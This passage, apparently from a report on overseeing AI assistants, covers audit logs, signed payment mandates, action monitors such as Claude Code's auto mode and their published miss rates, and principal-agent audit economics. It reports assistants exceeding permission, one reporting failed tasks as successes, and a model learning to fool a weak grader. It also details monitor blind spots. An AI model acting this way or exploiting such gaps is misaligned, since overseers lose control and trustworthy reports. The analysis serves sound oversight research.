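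Later, someone changes entry 2 to "Archived a letter from the mortgage lender". The second fingerprint becomes *h*′(2), which differs from *h*(2). The third becomes *H*(*h*′(2), entry 3), which differs from *h*(3) even though nobody has touched entry 3. The person can recalculate the chain to make it consistent, but can't make it end in the *h*(3) that the user saved. Deleting entry 2 fails for the same reason. But if nobody outside the company had saved *h*(3), the rewritten chain would pass inspection.

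The chain offers no protection against an action that never entered the log. If the assistant deleted the letter through a channel that the harness didn't record, the chain would run from entry 1 straight to the flight:

*H*(*H*(*h*(0), entry 1), entry 3).

This chain is valid, and so is one containing an entry that was false from the start. If the harness copied the assistant's own description and wrote "archived" when the letter had been deleted, the chain would preserve the error. A hash chain would also not have filled the gap in Qu and colleagues' shell-command record. Finding such gaps requires comparing the log with other records.

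### Signed purchase mandates

For purchases, the comparison can use evidence from parties unconnected with the assistant. A receipt proves what the shop sold but usually doesn't record what the buyer wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records this in mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the user has authorised. Signing a mandate requires a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that the wording hasn't changed.

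A user who is present at checkout signs a cart mandate, which covers the exact items and price. If the assistant is to buy something later, the user signs an intent mandate with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The bank and the payment network receive a separate payment mandate, which records that an AI assistant took part and whether the user was present.

Suppose a user signs an intent mandate for a flight to Lisbon on 3 May, costing up to €300, and the assistant buys one for 4 May at €280. The bank can see that the date is wrong by comparing the mandate with the ticket, without needing the assistant's explanation or the harness's log.

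But the comparison only tests the conditions in the mandate. The assistant that bought the $450 item and passed over the $425 offer would still have satisfied a mandate to spend less than $500. An assistant may also draft the mandate from the user's request. If it gets the date wrong and the user signs without reading closely, the signature makes the mistake look authorised. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so we shouldn't assume that people will read mandates more carefully. For much of an assistant's other work, such as tidying an inbox, no seller or bank holds a second record.

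### Which records users can get

In 2025, leading products gave users different records. Claude Code saved a transcript of each session on the user's own computer, including commands and their results, and deleted it after 30 days by default. OpenAI's Operator kept conversations and browser screenshots in the user's account until the user deleted them, and OpenAI could then hold them for up to 90 more days. Google's Gemini stored a user's activity for 18 months by default, and the user could change that period or download the records. Companies often revise these terms.

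Of these records, Claude Code's is the closest to a log of actions, but mostly programmers read it. Screenshots can show that Operator reached a checkout page, but finding the moment it ticked a box may take a long search. Records can also expire before a user needs them. If an assistant deletes a lender's letter in March and the lender writes again in June, a transcript kept for only 30 days will already be gone.

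European data protection law also lets people ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. This is useful in a dispute, but the company normally has a month to reply, which is too slow for checking the day's work. The law also doesn't require the company to have recorded every action the assistant took.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires logs only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. Providers, which develop the system, and deployers, which use it in their work, must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. An assistant that clears a private inbox and books a trip would ordinarily not be classed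 as high-risk.

Even where the duty applies, it doesn't give each user the right to read the log. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 also postponed it, along with the other high-risk duties, until 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

### The privacy objection

A complete log of an assistant's work could be more sensitive than the inbox. It might put medical results, bank details and passwords in one file, along with messages from people who never agreed to be recorded. Chan and colleagues weighed this risk when they considered activity logs. Users may not be able to rely on deletion to remove the risk. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted.

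It helps to log an action without its content. The log can hold a message's ID number and leave the text in the mail account. If someone may later need to prove what the message said, the harness can add a salted hash, which is a fingerprint of the text combined with a random number. Without the random number in the hash, an outsider could guess a short message such as "yes", compute its fingerprint and look for a match.

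The user would keep the text and the random number on their own device. Deleting both wouldn't break the hash chain, because the chain covers only the fingerprint. The log would still prove that the assistant deleted something at 14:02, but nobody could recover what it was.

Such a sparse log protects privacy but makes departures harder to detect. Once the assistant has permanently deleted a message, the user can't look it up by its number, and needs at least the sender and subject to know what is missing. It would make sense to record more about actions that are hard to undo, such as permanent deletions, payments and sent messages, and to keep those details for as long as the user could still act on them. For messages the assistant only opened, a list of their numbers would usually be enough. That list is worth keeping because it may be the only evidence of where the assistant found a private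 detail that later turns up in an email to a stranger.

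## Can a second system watch on the user's behalf?

Few people will read several hundred log entries to check an afternoon's work. A monitor can read them all, and if it runs before the harness carries out an action, it can stop a departure as well as record it. The best-documented example is auto mode, the monitor that Anthropic built for Claude Code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

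### How auto mode decides on an action

Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches", and the assistant proposes a command that deletes every matching branch from a server the whole team uses. The harness first determines whether the action needs a check. According to Anthropic, it lets through tools that can't change anything, such as file search, along with edits to files inside the project and narrow types of command that the user approved in advance. Everything else goes to the monitor, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The harness also suspends any user rule that would approve almost any command, because such rules would let the most dangerous commands bypass the monitor.

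The monitor receives the user's messages, the assistant's actions so far and the proposed command. Its instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion, switching off logging and sending data to a service the user never named. They also list a few exceptions and the places that count as the user's own environment, which is only the project's repository unless the user adds others.

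Anthropic withholds the assistant's messages, which might contain excuses, from the monitor. It also withholds the results of the assistant's actions, such as the contents of a web page, which might contain instructions that an attacker planted. A separate program scans those results and warns the assistant about anything suspicious. When Anthropic gave the monitor both the assistant's messages and the results, it did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages as well, the monitor missed the fewest departures but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

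Without the results, if the assistant cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the monitor can't tell whether the assistant looked it up or made it up. Anthropic has since restored some context by giving the monitor selected facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

The monitor first gives only a yes or no on whether to allow an action, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it reads the same material again and reasons before deciding. In the branch example, it should conclude that the request was vague, that nobody can undo the deletion, and that the programmer may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The harness then returns the refusal to the assistant with a reason, so that the assistant can try something safer. After repeated blocks, the harness passes the decision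 to the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

OpenAI released a comparable monitor for its coding assistant, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model that approves or denies any action that would reach outside a restricted workspace. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, this model receives the planned action and recent context, and can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough.

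### What the published error rates measure

In March 2026, Anthropic reported auto mode's errors on three sets of actions: 10,000 that Claude Code took for its employees, 52 overreaching actions from real sessions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

| | Proper actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
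| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the share of overreaching actions that get through, to 17%. Anthropic calls this figure "the honest number" and concedes that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

The 17% figure comes from about nine missed actions out of 52, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes departures that nobody noticed, which a monitor may also be more likely to miss.

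Anthropic later hired Apollo Research to attack the monitor with artificial cases. The monitor's miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns against treating this as the miss rate in real use, and its August announcement gives no new figure for real overreaching actions.

### Why an independent test found 81% missed

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the limits of the permission were not. The requests covered four tasks: deleting branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out old build files. They varied in how precisely they named the target, how much an action could affect and how risky the setting was. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers judged whether each one stayed within the user's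 permission.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the totals. The published rates imply how those totals divide between actions the monitor checked and file edits it never received.

| | Overstepped, blocked | Overstepped, missed | Permitted, blocked | Permitted, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the monitor | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| Edits inside the project | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
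| Total | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode missed 115 of 142 oversteps (81.0%), compared with Anthropic's figure of 17%. Part of the gap arises because auto mode did not check file edits, which accounted for 51 of the oversteps (36%). But it also missed 70.3% of the oversteps it did check, and it blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions had each seemed clearly wrong to someone, whereas Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side to make the boundary hard to find. They say their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's. Neither figure is the miss rate an ordinary user should expect, because that depends on how often the user's requests are ambiguous.

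The monitor missed 94.4% of oversteps in the scenarios with the narrowest reach and 77.6% in those with the widest. It wrongly blocked 9.2% of permitted actions in low-risk settings and 34.8% in high-risk ones. It seems to respond more to how dangerous an action looks than to whether the user allowed it, which fits Anthropic's finding that most misses came from misjudging consent. The test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic gave the monitor more context, so the current version may do better.

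### Judging actions on a screen

Auto mode mostly checks commands. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, tested monitors on assistants that use a mouse and keyboard. They call an action aligned if it serves the user's instruction and nobody else's, causes no unauthorised or unwanted result, and could reasonably be a step towards finishing the task. A clumsy or unsuccessful attempt still counts as aligned. Their benchmark, MisActBench, contains 2,264 steps from 558 runs. Human annotators marked 1,000 of the steps as misaligned and sorted them into three kinds:

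- Malicious instruction following (562 steps), such as obeying text that an attacker planted in a web page.
- Harmful unintended behaviour (210 steps), such as deleting a file because of faulty reasoning.
- Other task-irrelevant behaviour (228 steps), such as opening an unrelated application.

The assistant's own errors were too rare to collect in quantity, so the researchers inserted unwanted subtasks into normal runs.

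They then compared two existing methods with their own, DeAction. DeAction first does a quick check and passes actions that are obviously proper. For the others, it looks for planted instructions, works out what the click or keystroke would do, predicts the result and compares that result with the request. In the results below, all three methods used GPT-5.1 Thinking. F1 combines the hit rate and the precision, and is high only when both are high.

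| Method | Hit rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeAction | 76.8% | 89.9% | 82.8% |
| Task Shield | 73.6% | 61.3% | 66.9% |
| InferAct | 70.1% | 56.0% | 62.3% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, InferAct caught 96.0% of misaligned steps, but only 48.4% of the steps it flagged were misaligned, compared with 44.2% for a monitor that flagged every step. With DeAction, planted instructions were the easiest to detect. The assistant's own departures, which a user is likely to meet even without an attacker, were harder to detect.

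These scores come from a February preprint and models released in 2025. The conference abstract of *When Actions Go Off-Task* claims a lead of more than 12 F1 points over other methods, down from more than 15 in the preprint.

### What an alarm is worth when departures are rare

In both of these benchmarks, about half the actions were departures. Departures are presumably much rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of alarms would be false. Suppose an assistant takes 1,000 actions, one of which is a departure, and the monitor has a hit rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. On average, the monitor would raise 0.83 true alarms and about four false ones (999 × 0.004), so only about one alarm in six would be real.

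With a base rate *b*, a hit rate *h* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

About two in three alarms would be real if one action in 100 were a departure, but only about one in 50 would be real if one action in 10,000 were. The same calculation shows why Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce false alarms, and what MisActBench's best result would mean in daily use.

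| Monitor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms per 1,000 actions | False alarms per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first pass only | 93.4% | 8.5% | 0.93 | 85 |
| Auto mode, both passes | 83% | 0.4% | 0.83 | 4 |
| DeAction | 76.8% | 6.8% | 0.77 | 68 |

DeAction's false-alarm rate follows from its precision and hit rate. With one departure in 1,000 actions, its 89.9% precision would fall to about 1%.

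A rate of one real alarm in six is tolerable in auto mode because a false alarm usually just makes the assistant try once more, without interrupting the user. If every alarm became an approval prompt, most prompts would be for proper actions, and users would have good reason to start approving them without reading them.

Counting alarms is therefore a poor way to judge a monitor. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocks at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, and treats this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one block, if the errors are independent.

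An action that the monitor allows is less likely to be a departure. In the example, the chance falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 5,900. This reduction is worthwhile, but the user still cannot tell which of the allowed actions are departures.

### Watching a whole run for signs of trouble

A monitor can also follow the assistant's behaviour over many steps instead of judging each action separately. Kumar and colleagues tested CURA, a monitor of this kind, on 361 desktop tasks. The assistant completed 290 and failed 71. It reported 64 of the failures as successes, and in 61 of those it mentioned no obstacle. The assistant had a command for declaring failure but never used it in roughly 9,100 calls to the model.

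At each step, CURA takes six measurements. They cover how much the assistant writes, whether it has recently used phrases such as "not working", how unusual the step's timing and length are, how far the next screen differs from a prediction, how new that screen is, and how the assistant moves between screens it has already visited. CURA combines them into a score *S*(*t*), which is higher when the step looks less like part of a successful run. It then updates a running total:

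*W*(*t*) = max(0, *W*(*t* − 1) + *S*(*t*) − 0.5).

The total starts at zero and can't fall below it, so a long run of normal steps doesn't cancel out later odd ones. In the main test, CURA raised an alarm when the total reached 16.97. If every step scored 2.5, each would add 2 to the total and the alarm would come at the ninth step. After a single odd step with that score, the total would soon fall back.

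The researchers set the threshold using only successful runs, so they didn't need examples of failure. With a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10%, CURA raised an alarm in 42.3% of failed runs and 6.6% of successful ones. The alarm came a median of 31 steps before the run ended. These rates amount to about 30 real alarms and 19 false ones, a much better ratio than in the auto mode example, mainly because one task in five failed. CURA's rates also apply to whole tasks, whereas auto mode's apply to single actions.

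An alarm during the run leaves time to step in. On 70 of the failed tasks, the researchers ran the assistant again and had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, intervene whenever the alarm sounded. It intervened in 38 and rescued 23. Using the stronger model to plan all 70 from the start also rescued 23, so intervening only after an alarm gave the same result while using the stronger model on about half as many tasks. Some tasks may have succeeded on the second attempt by chance.

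CURA detected failures best when the assistant struggled for a long time. It caught 61% of failures in tasks involving several applications, 22% in browser tasks and none in document or media-player tasks, where failed runs tended to be short and smooth. In one document task, the assistant carried out its plan correctly, but the plan assumed the wrong style. A run that deleted the letter from the mortgage lender would look much the same, because an assistant that confidently mistook the letter for an advertisement would have no reason to hesitate.

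The threshold also becomes less reliable when the assistant changes. When the researchers gave the assistant a stronger planner, the false-alarm rate tripled, so a company would need to recalibrate the alarm after such a change. All the results come from an assistant that wasn't trying to avoid detection.

### What the monitor cannot know

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the monitor may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it lacks context about the user's environment. Both problems arise with the lender's letter. The user has said "clear my inbox", and an email monitor built like auto mode would see a command to delete certain message numbers. It wouldn't see the lender's name unless the command contained it, because Anthropic's design withholds from the monitor the emails the assistant has read. Even with the name, the monitor would have to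 guess whether this user keeps mail from the lender. It could refuse every deletion the user hadn't specified, but then the user would have to approve them one by one again.

Monitors can do far better when someone has written the permission down. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether monitors judge the same action differently when only the permission changes. For example, an assistant is allowed to issue a refund while its authority is active but not after someone has revoked it. Two of the eight monitors judged all 160 test cases correctly. A third, which looks for unsafe content in general, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. Auto mode wasn't among the eight, but the results suggest that a capable model can apply a clear permission, and that the difficulty comes from requests that leave the permission unstated.

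The monitor may also be unable to predict what an action will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a routine command for clearing old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another it also deletes the source code and the project's history. A monitor that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases. The researchers built 102 harmful tasks of this kind, each paired with a safe version. In a version of auto mode that used an OpenAI model as the monitor, 62.7% of the harmful tasks still ended in harm.

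The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated workspace with no network connection. A model reads a short report of what changed, and the harness then keeps the changes or restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced the built-in monitor in Claude Code, the harm rate fell to 6.9%, and the share of safe twins that it blocked fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. The same model made the decisions in both cases, so the improvement came from the better evidence. However, the researchers designed both the system and this benchmark, and the method works only for actions whose effects stay inside the workspace, because a harness can't undo a sent email or a payment.

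### Faults that the assistant and the monitor share

A monitor built on the assistant's own model, or a similar one, may misread a request in the same way as the assistant. When Anthropic launched auto mode, the monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which users could also choose as their assistant. If that model takes "clean up" as permission for a bulk deletion, it may also approve the deletion as the monitor. None of these studies measured how often this happens. Researchers could test one monitor on departures by its own model and on departures by other models that are equally hard to detect.

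Using a different model as a second monitor might catch more errors, but it also adds false alarms. In a larger test by Jing and colleagues, one model judged 1,215 requests against written access rules and wrongly approved one. Adding another reviewer prevented that error but also blocked 171 permitted requests that the first model had allowed.

A monitor can also block an action without having found a problem. When Jing and colleagues required a small model to write a detailed review, it gave no usable decision in 117 to 124 of 160 cases, depending on the run, and the system blocked the action each time. Someone who counted only the forbidden actions it blocked would mistake many of these malfunctions for detections.

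### Whose rules the monitor enforces

The company that runs a monitor decides how cautious the monitor is. Anthropic's second pass interrupts users far less often but lets more overreaching actions through. Many users would accept that trade-off, but someone with irreplaceable files might not.

Some rules override the user. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve an action that sends code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks for it. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a blocked action, but OpenAI says the reviewer may refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of block. Such rules can protect users from their own mistakes, but they also mean the monitor enforces the provider's standards as well as the user's instructions. An employer's administrators can also add their own rules.

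Both companies let people read the default rules, so outsiders can check what the monitor is supposed to block. However, the rules Anthropic describes would not catch purchases steered towards a provider's partners.

### Review after the fact, and who hears about it

Providers can also review whole sessions after they end, which may reveal problems that no single action shows. OpenAI uses such a system to review its own staff's use of coding assistants. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reported that over five months the system covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. It also flagged every case that employees had separately reported. That is encouraging, but employees could report only what they had noticed, so it doesn't show how many unnoticed departures the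 system missed.

Users may not learn what a monitor finds. Auto mode sends its refusals to the assistant first. If the monitor finds something wrong in work that the assistant handed to a subagent, that warning also goes to the assistant, and the user may have to rely on the assistant's closing message to hear about it. In Codex, users can open a list of up to ten recent refusals in each conversation, but it covers only the actions that the monitor stopped.

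Findings from a later review matter more to the user, because the harm may already have happened. OpenAI's alerts went to its internal safety and security teams. Anthropic found serious harm that users hadn't requested in flagged sessions, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether it had told the people affected.

A user who received a notice such as "on 3 March the assistant permanently deleted a message from your mortgage lender" would know what to put right. Providers have reasons for caution, because false alarms would worry people, notices would remind users that the company reviews private sessions, and a notice could be used as evidence against the company in a dispute. The number of notices looks like a smaller obstacle. OpenAI's moderate alerts came to fewer than one in 10,000 sessions, and at that rate a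 person could confirm each finding before the company wrote to the user.

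## Is an assistant harder to monitor than a human delegate?

Employers and clients have always depended on people whose work they mostly don't see. They manage with pay, audits, colleagues and the threat of dismissal, and economists have worked out in some detail when these methods help. Most of these methods work because the delegate has something to lose. An AI assistant doesn't, but the software it runs in can keep far better records than most people do.

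### The three costs of delegation

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) analyses contracts in which one person performs a service for another and receives some authority to make decisions. If both look after their own interests, the delegate won't always do what is best for the principal. The resulting cost has three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to keep the delegate in line, which includes setting budgets and rules as well as watching. Bonding costs are what the delegate spends to guarantee good conduct or to ensure compensation, as when a broker buys insurance. The residual loss is the harm from decisions that still differ from those best for the principal.

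A sensible principal tries to minimise the sum of monitoring effort and residual loss, which usually means accepting some loss. Suppose a user delegates an inbox that would take five hours to clear by hand. Checking all the assistant's actions would take the user four hours and leave no loss. Checking nothing would leave mistakes that take three hours to fix, on average. Checking only the deleted mail from familiar senders would take half an hour and leave mistakes that take an hour to fix. This gives the lowest total, an hour and a half.

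An assistant is harder to monitor than a person if the user needs more resources to reduce the loss from departures from intended behaviour to the same level. Some departures go undetected with every delegate, so their occurrence with an assistant doesn't by itself show that it is harder to monitor.

Bonding changes most when the delegate is software, because the company behind it has to provide any guarantee, such as a promise to refund a wrong purchase.

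### Why even a poor signal has value

Economists call it hidden action when the principal sees the outcome but not what the delegate did. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) models a delegate who chooses how much effort to put in. Effort is unpleasant, and the result depends partly on luck. Fixed pay gives the delegate no reason to try, while pay that depends on the result exposes the delegate to the risk of bad luck, which people generally dislike. The best contract balances the incentive to work against this risk.

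Now suppose that both sides also see a second signal, *y*, such as a supervisor's impression. Holmstrom proved that a contract using *y* can make both of them better off if, and only if, *y* carries some information about effort that *x* doesn't. The signal is worthless when the joint probability of *x* and *y* has the form

*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*; *a*).

Effort appears only in *h*, alongside the result, so anyone who knows the result learns nothing more about effort from the signal. In every other case the signal helps, however noisy it is.

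The paper's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The machine can also fail because of a part he doesn't control. If nobody can tell which part failed, he sometimes loses money through bad luck. If the owner can find out, the contract can pay him more when the part he doesn't control failed, and the owner then pays less for the same effort. The proof assumes that this kind of information is free to collect, and it doesn't show how much the information is worth.

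In the 1979 model, information improves conduct only through pay. Firms also use other means, and Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his work moved on to employees with several tasks and to incentives other than money. But an assistant doesn't work for pay, and as far as anyone knows it doesn't find effort unpleasant. The conflict in the model arises because the delegate dislikes effort, so a delegate that didn't mind effort would cause no trouble there. Assistants still depart from intended behaviour, often because they have misread a request or lost an instruction.

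A log entry about the mortgage lender's letter is still valuable because it lets the user restore the letter, narrow the assistant's permissions or switch to another product, none of which requires the assistant to care about the outcome.

### Work that the buyer can't judge afterwards

Sometimes a principal can learn little even from the result. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for such cases. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) contrasts them with three more familiar kinds of purchase: those whose qualities everyone already knows, such as petrol; those a buyer can inspect in the shop, such as clothes; and those a buyer can judge only after opening them, such as wine. The buyer of a credence good may not know even afterwards whether it was what they needed.

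Emons (1997) points out in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that if a mechanic replaces brake shoes too early, the new ones work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty. A bad result can also mislead, since a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up. Customers therefore still worry after paying the bill that the work was unnecessary or never done, according to Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*.

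Much of an assistant's work is of this kind. A user who receives a valid ticket for the right day doesn't know whether the assistant passed over a better one. Like the mechanic, the assistant both decides what the job requires and carries it out. For example, it chooses which messages count as junk and then deletes them.

Fama and Jensen (1983) argue that organisations of many kinds separate the people who propose and carry out decisions from those who approve and monitor them. A car owner can get a similar check by asking a second mechanic, but this takes time and money. Asking a second AI assistant to check how the first handled an inbox may cost only pennies, but the check is worth having only if the second assistant doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

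### How an audit deters a person

Audits let a principal protect a large amount of work by checking a small part of it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time in another way. In the simplest case, cheating is worth *g*, the chance of getting caught is *q* and the penalty is *F*. Cheating doesn't pay if

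*qF* > *g*.

If an employee could gain $100 from a false expense claim and the penalty would be as bad for them as losing $2,000, any chance of being caught above 5% is enough to deter them. An employer whose auditors always spot a false claim needs to check slightly more than one claim in 20. If the auditors spot only 40% of the false claims they check, the employer has to check more than one in eight, because 12.5% × 40% = 5%.

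This assumes that people care only about the average outcome. Becker allows for their attitude to risk by writing the value of an offence as

*pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*),

where *p* is the chance of conviction, *Y* is the income from the offence, *f* is the penalty and *U* measures how much the person values a given income. Raising *p* and lowering *f* by the same percentage leaves the average income unchanged. It deters people who like risk, but makes the offence more attractive to people who dislike it. Judges commonly believe that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and in this model that would mean offenders like risk.

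In theory, the least expensive way to deter anyone who dislikes risk is to check very rarely and punish very heavily. Holmstrom notes that an arbitrarily small chance of a check is enough if the check reveals exactly what the delegate did and penalties can be as high as needed. In practice, penalties are limited. Becker mentions that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems too harsh.

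### What an audit does for an assistant

Suppose an employer checks 5% of 1,000 expense claims and catches every bad claim it checks. If that is just enough to deter the staff, they may submit no false claims. An assistant that fills in 1% of the claims wrongly, whatever the penalty, will produce ten bad ones. On average, the audit will catch 0.5 of them and miss 9.5.

It is unclear whether assistants respond to penalties. A user can't fine one, and a reprimand normally has no effect on the model after the conversation ends. An instruction such as "auditors will review this session" might affect what the model does next, because it becomes part of the model's input. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra often wrote that it might be in a test, so a model can at least detect that it may be observed, but this doesn't show that a warning makes departures rarer. Researchers could test this by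 running the same tasks with and without the warning.

The nearest thing to a penalty for a model is training, where the developer lowers its reward for conduct that a grader catches. The inequality then applies to the average reward. A shortcut that earns 100 points but loses 2,000 when caught will lose points on average if the grader catches it more than 5% of the time. But a model in training learns mainly from its own attempts, whereas a person can read the rule. If the chance of detection is 5%, a model that takes the shortcut ten times has about a 60% chance of never being penalised. Training can also reward whatever the grader misses, as when the model in OpenAI's confession experiment learned to fool a weak judge. The developer controls this process, not the user.

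Companies do respond to penalties. If a provider earns $100 by steering a purchase to a partner, a 5% chance of a $2,000 penalty cancels the expected gain, just as it does for the employee. A company that wants to stop can also change every copy of its assistant at once. These are good reasons to aim penalties at the provider.

For the assistant itself, an audit is useful mainly for what it finds. If a fraction *d* of actions are departures and a reviewer catches a fraction *h* of the ones they look at, the chance that *n* random reviews reveal at least one is

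1 − (1 − *dh*)^*n*.

If one action in 100 departs from intended behaviour, reviewers who recognise every departure they see would need to check 299 actions to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If they recognise only 40% of departures, close to the 39% of silent defects that participants fixed in the programming study, they would need to check 748.

| Departures among all actions | Perfect reviews needed | Reviews needed with a 40% hit rate |
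|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 149 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 748 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 7,488 |

At five minutes each, 299 reviews would take 25 hours and 748 would take 62. Few users would spend that long, and those who did might find only one departure. If the assistant had taken 10,000 actions, 100 of them would be departures, and a user who reviewed 299 actions without error would find only about three of them on average.

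An audit that finds no departures puts an upper limit on the departure rate. If 299 reviews find none, and the reviewers would have caught any departure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. If the reviewers catch only 40% of departures, the same result rules out only rates above about 2.5%.

These calculations assume that departures occur independently. An assistant's mistakes are more likely to cluster, because one misreading can affect, for example, every message from a bank. A user who knows this can check a few items of each kind instead of sampling at random from the whole log, and will often find the fault sooner.

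Firms often save money by investigating only when a result looks bad. Holmstrom shows that this can be worthwhile, because the savings may outweigh the information lost. But this approach misses silent departures, where the result looks fine, so some checks have to cover work that nobody has reason to doubt.

### How human misconduct comes to light

The best figures on how organisations catch dishonest staff come from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators. It analyses 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. In every case, someone deliberately misused their employer's resources to enrich themselves.

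Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, internal audit 15%, and management review 13%. Only about 1% came out through a confession. Tips have been the most common source in every edition since the first in 1996.

The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third were detected within six months, and 5% lasted more than five years. Frauds found through surveillance or monitoring lasted a median of six months, compared with 24 for those the organisation learned about from the police. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted eight months and those by owners and executives 23, perhaps because people with more authority can override the checks on them.

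These figures cover only frauds that were discovered, so they don't show what share of frauds organisations detect. The true median duration may also be longer, since frauds still running aren't in the sample. The cases exclude honest mistakes, which make up a large part of what goes wrong with assistants. But they do show how much the supervision of people depends on other people reporting problems.

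### Who would tip off an assistant's user?

Employees supplied 55% of the tips in ACFE's cases, so they exposed about a quarter of all the frauds. An employee may see a colleague's odd invoice or hear an inconsistent story. An assistant that clears a private inbox has no colleagues to notice such things. Without employees' tips, some of those frauds would have been discovered in other ways, so the share missed would be less than a quarter, but it would still be large.

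Outsiders such as customers, vendors and competitors supplied another 34% of tips, or about 15% of all cases. They are the most promising replacement. A friend who receives a strange email may ask whether the user meant to send it, a hotel may query two bookings for the same night, and the mortgage lender will eventually write again. But the shop that sold the $450 item has no reason to mention the $425 one. Outsiders can help only when a departure reaches them and they know enough about the user's wishes to find it odd.

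Outsiders also need somewhere to report problems. Organisations with a hotline or similar channel detected fraud after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 for those without one, although such organisations may also be better run in other ways. A shop that notices something strange about an order from an assistant often can't tell which user the assistant is acting for. Chan and colleagues considered identifiers as a way to make assistants more visible, and these could include a contact address for the user.

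Other software can do part of the monitoring. In the X-ray experiments, other assistants often found an error before the person did, and a provider's monitor can read everything and flag problems. However, the user receives a warning only if the company has built a way to deliver it.

Human delegates also show warning signs in their behaviour. In 84% of the cases, the fraudster had shown at least one, such as an unusually close relationship with a vendor. ACFE lists a refusal to take holidays among the signs linked to the largest losses, which may suggest that the person fears what a replacement would find. An assistant has no life outside the task that could arouse suspicion, and it shows no sign of difficulty when it has confidently misread a request.

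### What the law expects of a delegate

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, imposes duties on delegates that make misconduct easier to discover and prove. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of US law, includes duties of loyalty, disclosure and account-keeping.

A loyal delegate acts for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the work and takes no secret payment from the other side. A principal who discovers that a delegate took a hidden commission on a purchase can generally claim the commission without proving that the purchase was a bad one. This helps most with credence goods, where such proof is rarely available because buyers can't easily judge quality even after the purchase.

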